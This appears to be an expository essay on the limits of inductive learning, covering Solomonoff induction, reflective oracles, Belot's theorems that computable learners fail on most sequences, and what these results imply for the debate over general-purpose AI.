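A different kind of oracle, called a reflective oracle, does produce a class that contains a best forecaster. It takes a program that can toss coins and query the same oracle, and answers whether the program's probability of printing 1 is above or below a given threshold. The answer is correct, except that it may be random when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

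This exception prevents the usual contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the value at which random answers are allowed.

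Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies the sources that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every ordinary computable source. One source in the class dominates all the others, and programs with the same oracle can compute its forecasts, so it is optimal for a class that it belongs to.

Kusum also shows that this forecaster learns partial patterns. For example, if every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule, the forecaster's probability for the correct even-numbered bit tends to one. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that *M* can fail on such data, although a version of *M* rescaled to restore the lost probability succeeds.

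*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that reflective oracles are not computable, though at least one is limit-computable. The choice of oracle also matters. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that for any source, some reflective oracle makes it computable. But Belot's theorem still applies once the oracle is fixed, so the optimal forecaster learns only a meagre set of all sources.

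### Whether simplicity does the work

In the formula for *M*, a ten-bit input gets 1,024 times the weight of a twenty-bit input. Many defenders see this weighting as the method's main merit. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as embodying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, calls Solomonoff induction the optimal solution to sequence prediction.

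Sterkenburg replies that the proof of success uses only dominance. A mixture dominates every source to which it gives positive weight, whether it gives more weight to short programs, to long ones or to neither. Any positive computable weights on the semi-computable semi-measures give a forecaster that learns every computable source. These mixtures are exactly the forecasters obtained by feeding random bits to universal machines. The class of forecasters stays the same if the bits come from a biased coin, but an input's weight then depends on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length.

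One defence of *M* is that it learns sources with short programs quickly, since Young bounds its excess loss by the length of the shortest program for the source. Any weighting, though, gives quick learning of the sources it favours, and no weighting can favour every source, because the weights cannot add up to more than 1. Favouring short programs is a good policy if the sources one meets tend to have short programs, but the theorems do not show that they do.

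Program length also depends on the machine. Switching from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because each can imitate the other, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that the field usually considers the choice of universal machine largely insignificant, though Young accepts that a poor choice can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

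Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. On a natural machine, the shortest program for endless 0s is shorter than the shortest program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. On a gruesome machine, it is longer. If the shortest program on a gruesome machine is 20 bits for endless 0s and 3 bits for the sequence that switches to 1s, then after ten 0s the switch has 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) times the weight of endless 0s.

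Defenders usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Forecasters built on different machines dominate each other, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem their forecasts almost surely converge. When critics object that none of these forecasters is computable, defenders usually reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth's dilemma is that the two replies do not work together. Every computable forecaster gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may give probability zero to different ones. The approximations then need not converge, and one of them must give positive probability to their ending up in maximal disagreement.

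One could allow only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable patterns before any data arrive. Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. One could also keep the uncomputable probabilities as one's real beliefs and use approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold such beliefs.

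Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method until someone justifies a particular machine. For the same reason, Sterkenburg doubts that the simplicity bias measured in neural networks can stand in for Solomonoff's. Justifying one machine over another would require arguing that we should expect some patterns more than others.

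## What the theorems imply for general-purpose learners

In December 2025, two AI researchers disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun had said on a podcast that there is "no such thing", because human intelligence, which is what people mean by the term, is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, one of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

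Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted the no-free-lunch point that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it is learning. But he wrote that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He argued that human brains and AI foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

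Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues gave a longer reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny that people can do either. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they argue, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

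Learning "anything computable" is very close to the task that Belot studied, so his theorems help show which parts of the claim are true, though neither man was discussing Belot.

### Two readings of "anything computable"

The claim that a general-purpose computer can learn any computable pattern is trivially true if each pattern can have its own program, because that program can have the pattern built in. But Putnam's diagonal construction shows that no single program that always gives a guess can learn every computable pattern from the data alone. Belot adds that the computable sequences such a program learns form an effectively meagre set, even if learning only requires its errors to become rare.

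A computer that can run any program still needs a method for choosing the right one, and the theorems apply to that method. Suppose a neural network could produce any computable pattern with the right weights. The training procedure has to find those weights from the data. Once we fix the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, the whole system is one computable rule that turns past bits into a guess.

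Random starting weights do not avoid the problem. We can build a computable sequence by always choosing the bit the system is less likely to predict. The system is then right about each bit with probability at most 1/2, so the chance that it is right about every bit from some point on is also at most 1/2.

Extra time, memory and data do not help either, because Belot's learners already have endless data and can do any finite amount of computing before each guess.

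One version of Hassabis's claim is true of a single program, Podnieks's predictor, which weakly learns every computable sequence. But it is hopelessly slow, because it reaches program number *N* only after about 2ᴺ bits. A ten-bit program can have a number around 1,000, so the predictor might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits of data before trying it. If it tried the first √*n* programs after *n* bits, instead of the first log₂ *n*, its errors would still become rare, and it would reach the ten-bit programs after about a million bits. But it would reach the 100-bit programs only after about 2²⁰⁰ bits. On data that no program generates, either version may run forever without answering.

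### What one machine can learn

By Bārzdiņš's theorem, a computable rule can learn a set of sequences exactly when some computable list contains them all. Belot notes an equivalent condition, which Blum and Blum credited independently to Adleman. It requires, roughly, that programs can generate all the sequences within a single computable time limit.

To see why a time limit is enough, suppose each program gets 2ⁿ steps to produce its *n*th bit. If it doesn't finish in time, we write 0 for that bit and go on. Every program then yields an infinite sequence, so we can compute a list of these sequences, which includes every sequence that some program generates within the limit. A machine can learn them all by always predicting the next bit of the first sequence on the list that fits the data. The same argument works for much longer limits, as long as a program can calculate them.

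A machine's speed restricts what it can learn. By the next-value standard, a machine learns exactly the sequences produced by taking some starting string and repeatedly appending the machine's guesses. If it takes at most *n*² steps to guess from *n* bits, a program can generate the *n*th bit of any such sequence in roughly *n*³ steps, so the machine cannot learn patterns that take much longer to generate. Allowing more time per guess makes more patterns learnable, but no computable time limit is enough for all of them.

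Goldfeder and colleagues argue against truly general AI on the grounds that a system with finite energy must spread it over infinitely many tasks, which leaves nothing for each. But the machine with the clock learns infinitely many sequences using one short program, because it does not prepare for each separately.

Their point about limited resources is stronger when the limited resource is computation. Suppose we know that the data come from a program of at most 100 bits that keeps to the time limit, which leaves fewer than 2¹⁰¹ candidates. We can predict each bit by following the majority of the remaining candidates, then discard those that were wrong. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so this method makes at most 100 errors, however long the data continue. Belot's theorems don't rule out this method, but it is useless in practice because it has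 to run up to 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs.

Real machines also have limited memory, which makes them much weaker than Belot's learners. A device with *M* bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ internal states. If all its guesses are right from some point on, each new observation matches its guess, so its current state determines the next one. It must then return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps, and from there the data repeat. By the strict standard, it can therefore learn only sequences that eventually repeat. But even with 1,000 bits of memory, the cycle can be longer than any data anyone will ever collect, so this limit has no practical effect.

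Belot's theorems are also remote from practice, because they concern only the long run. However we change a rule's guesses about the first trillion bits, it will still learn the same sequences. The theorems therefore give no error rate at any finite time and do not limit how well a particular AI system can perform.

### Whether failure is typical

Belot also claims that failure is far more common than success, and how much this matters depends on how one compares infinite sets. In the topological sense, even very ordinary behaviour is rare. For example, the sequences in which the share of 1s converges to a limit form a meagre set. In the game that defines meagre sets, the second player can avoid all of these sequences by adding 1s on one turn until they make up nine-tenths of the string, adding 0s on the next turn until they make up nine-tenths, and continuing to alternate. The share of 1s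 then keeps rising and falling without converging.

Yet a fair coin produces a sequence in this set with probability one, since the share of 1s tends to 1/2. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, uses the sequences with limit 1/2 as a standard example of a set that has probability one but is topologically small. Anyone who expects long-run frequencies to converge therefore expects the data to be topologically unusual.

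For guessing bits, the two yardsticks agree under a fair coin, because every rule then fails with probability one. They can disagree under other probabilities. For example, if the sequence is certain to be 1111…, the rule "always guess 1" is certain to succeed.

Forecasting raises a further difficulty because it requires choosing a topology on sources. Belot considers the usual topology on sequences well motivated, but concedes that the one he uses for sources is one of several natural options. He leaves open whether learning would be as hard under the others.

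One alternative treats two sources as close only if they give nearly the same probability to every event. Even then, every source a forecaster learns has others arbitrarily close to it that the forecaster fails to learn. Suppose a source the forecaster learns generates the data, except for a one-in-a-million chance that the forecaster's evil twin generates all the data instead. This changes no event's probability by more than a millionth, but the forecaster doesn't learn the modified source, because learning requires success with probability one. Few users would care about such a failure, so a topological comparison can reveal little about the risk of failing.

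Belot had already used topology in a 2013 argument against Bayesians, who start with probabilities for hypotheses and update them as data arrive. A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that Bayesians must be certain that their probability for any hypothesis about the sequence will converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

Suppose a Bayesian assigns a probability to the hypothesis that a sequence eventually becomes all 0s, and that after any finite string, some continuation would raise this probability to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. On all but a meagre (topologically small) set of sequences, both happen infinitely often, so the probability never converges to 0 or 1. The Bayesian therefore succeeds only on a meagre set, but must give that set probability one. Belot considers this irrationally overconfident, because topological size, unlike the Bayesian's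 probabilities, does not depend on anyone's opinions.

Zaffora Blando shows, without judging the argument, that whether Bayesians face Belot's problem depends on the question they are trying to answer. For several classes of question that are close to continuous, which roughly means that finite data can settle them, Bayesians succeed on a topologically typical set of sequences too. One such question is whether a 1 ever appears. The first 1 settles it, so a Bayesian who rules out no finite string in advance can fail only on 0000…. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which failure is typical.

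Zaffora Blando also quotes an older defence by Brian Skyrms, who held that it makes no sense to ask Bayesians why the actual sequence should lie outside the set of failures, since they are already certain that it does. Their certainty does not show that they are right. The set of sequences on which they succeed is meagre, but this shows that they are wrong only if there is some reason to expect the actual sequence to be topologically typical.

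### Structure in the actual world

A common reply to no-free-lunch arguments is that the actual world is a special case. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out that our universe is far more orderly than one with its atoms placed at random, so a method's failure in random universes does not matter. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, adds that artificial general intelligence needs to perform well in only one universe. The sequences it handles worse than other methods may be random or designed to trick it.

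This is a good answer to arguments that average over all possible problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses such an average to conclude that any claim about general learning presupposes a structured distribution of tasks. Defenders of general AI can accept that conclusion and reply that tasks in our world have such structure.

However, assuming that the world is orderly does not by itself answer Belot. When the data are computable, every sequence follows an exact law, yet each computable learner still fails on all but an effectively meagre set. Even the highly orderly sequence 101010… defeats the majority rule. In general, a program can defeat a learner by running it and reversing its guesses, so the program is barely longer than the learner. For a learner to succeed, the world must therefore have the particular kinds of order that the learner can detect. Sequences designed to trick a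 learner can also be realistic, since an opponent with a copy of the learner can produce one.

Another argument on Arbital avoids this difficulty. Human intelligence works in the real world, so no correct theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well, because the same theorem would rule out the human brain, which is also a physical system. This establishes that human-level performance is possible, but not that brains or machines can learn everything. LeCun's side could accept the argument, because Goldfeder and colleagues stress that people are very useful without being general, and that AI could be too.

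### Justifying the choice of patterns

Every learner has to favour some patterns over others. Belot reads his theorems this way and describes the choice of a method as "a bet about what the world is like". Learning can be easy under a strong enough assumption, as it is for Laplace's rule when every bit comes from the same coin.

The theorems don't support even a preference for induction unless we assume something about which patterns will occur. The majority rule predicts that the future will resemble the past, and its evil twin predicts the opposite. Each learns a countable set of sequences, and by Sierpiński's theorem the two sets have the same topological structure, so neither counting nor topology gives us a reason to prefer the majority rule.

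Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms do not need a built-in assumption about which patterns to expect. The user supplies that assumption by choosing a model for the task, which is a set of hypotheses that the algorithm takes as input along with the data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that such an algorithm is justified if it does as well as possible relative to whatever model it is given. On this view, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, even though neither is good at every problem.

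In Belot's game, guessing from a list is an algorithm of the same kind, with the list as its model. It guesses the next term of the first sequence on the list that fits the data so far. If the true sequence is on the list, it eventually becomes the first that fits, so the algorithm learns every sequence on any list we give it. An algorithm that always makes the opposite guess fails on all of those sequences. The first algorithm is plainly the better way to use a list.

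Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on philosophers who hold that each inference rests on local assumptions about its own subject. These philosophers reject the demand, from David Hume's argument about induction, that we first show that the world in general is suited to induction. Their view suits a statistician who knows something about the task, but it helps less with a general-purpose learner, which is supposed to work without anyone choosing a new model for each task. The learner's model is then part of its design, and Belot's theorems apply to the whole system.

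The designers might hope to justify the built-in model by its past success. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain why this cannot be the whole answer. Suppose we are learning a function on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18. We have seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are

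$$f_1(x)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

At 0, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 9. Most people would choose the first. But each function belongs to a family of 361 similar functions, so the usual advice to choose from a small family does not favor either one.

Suppose evolution has to find the first function. Each creature in a huge population computes a fixed function and dies if it ever gives a wrong answer. If every possible function was equally common in the original population, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if suitable functions were more common to begin with. A learner that tries to infer from earlier tasks which functions to expect in the next one faces the same problem, because that inference is itself a learning problem.

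Ebtekar and colleagues look to Solomonoff induction for the missing bias. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff induction regularly appears in attempts to understand deep learning, such as that of Mingard and co-authors (2025). Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring accessible patterns, meaning those that a short program can produce using all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is highly accessible to someone with an internet connection, because a short command can fetch it. They prove that another predictor can do better than this form of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its own program already contains information about the data.

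The proposal replaces an absolute notion of simplicity with one that depends on the learner's situation. The ideal predictor is still uncomputable, so the diagonal construction still defeats any program used in its place. The proof also does not show that future data will follow the patterns a learner finds accessible. Two learners with different information may favour different patterns, and the theorem's guarantee applies equally to both.
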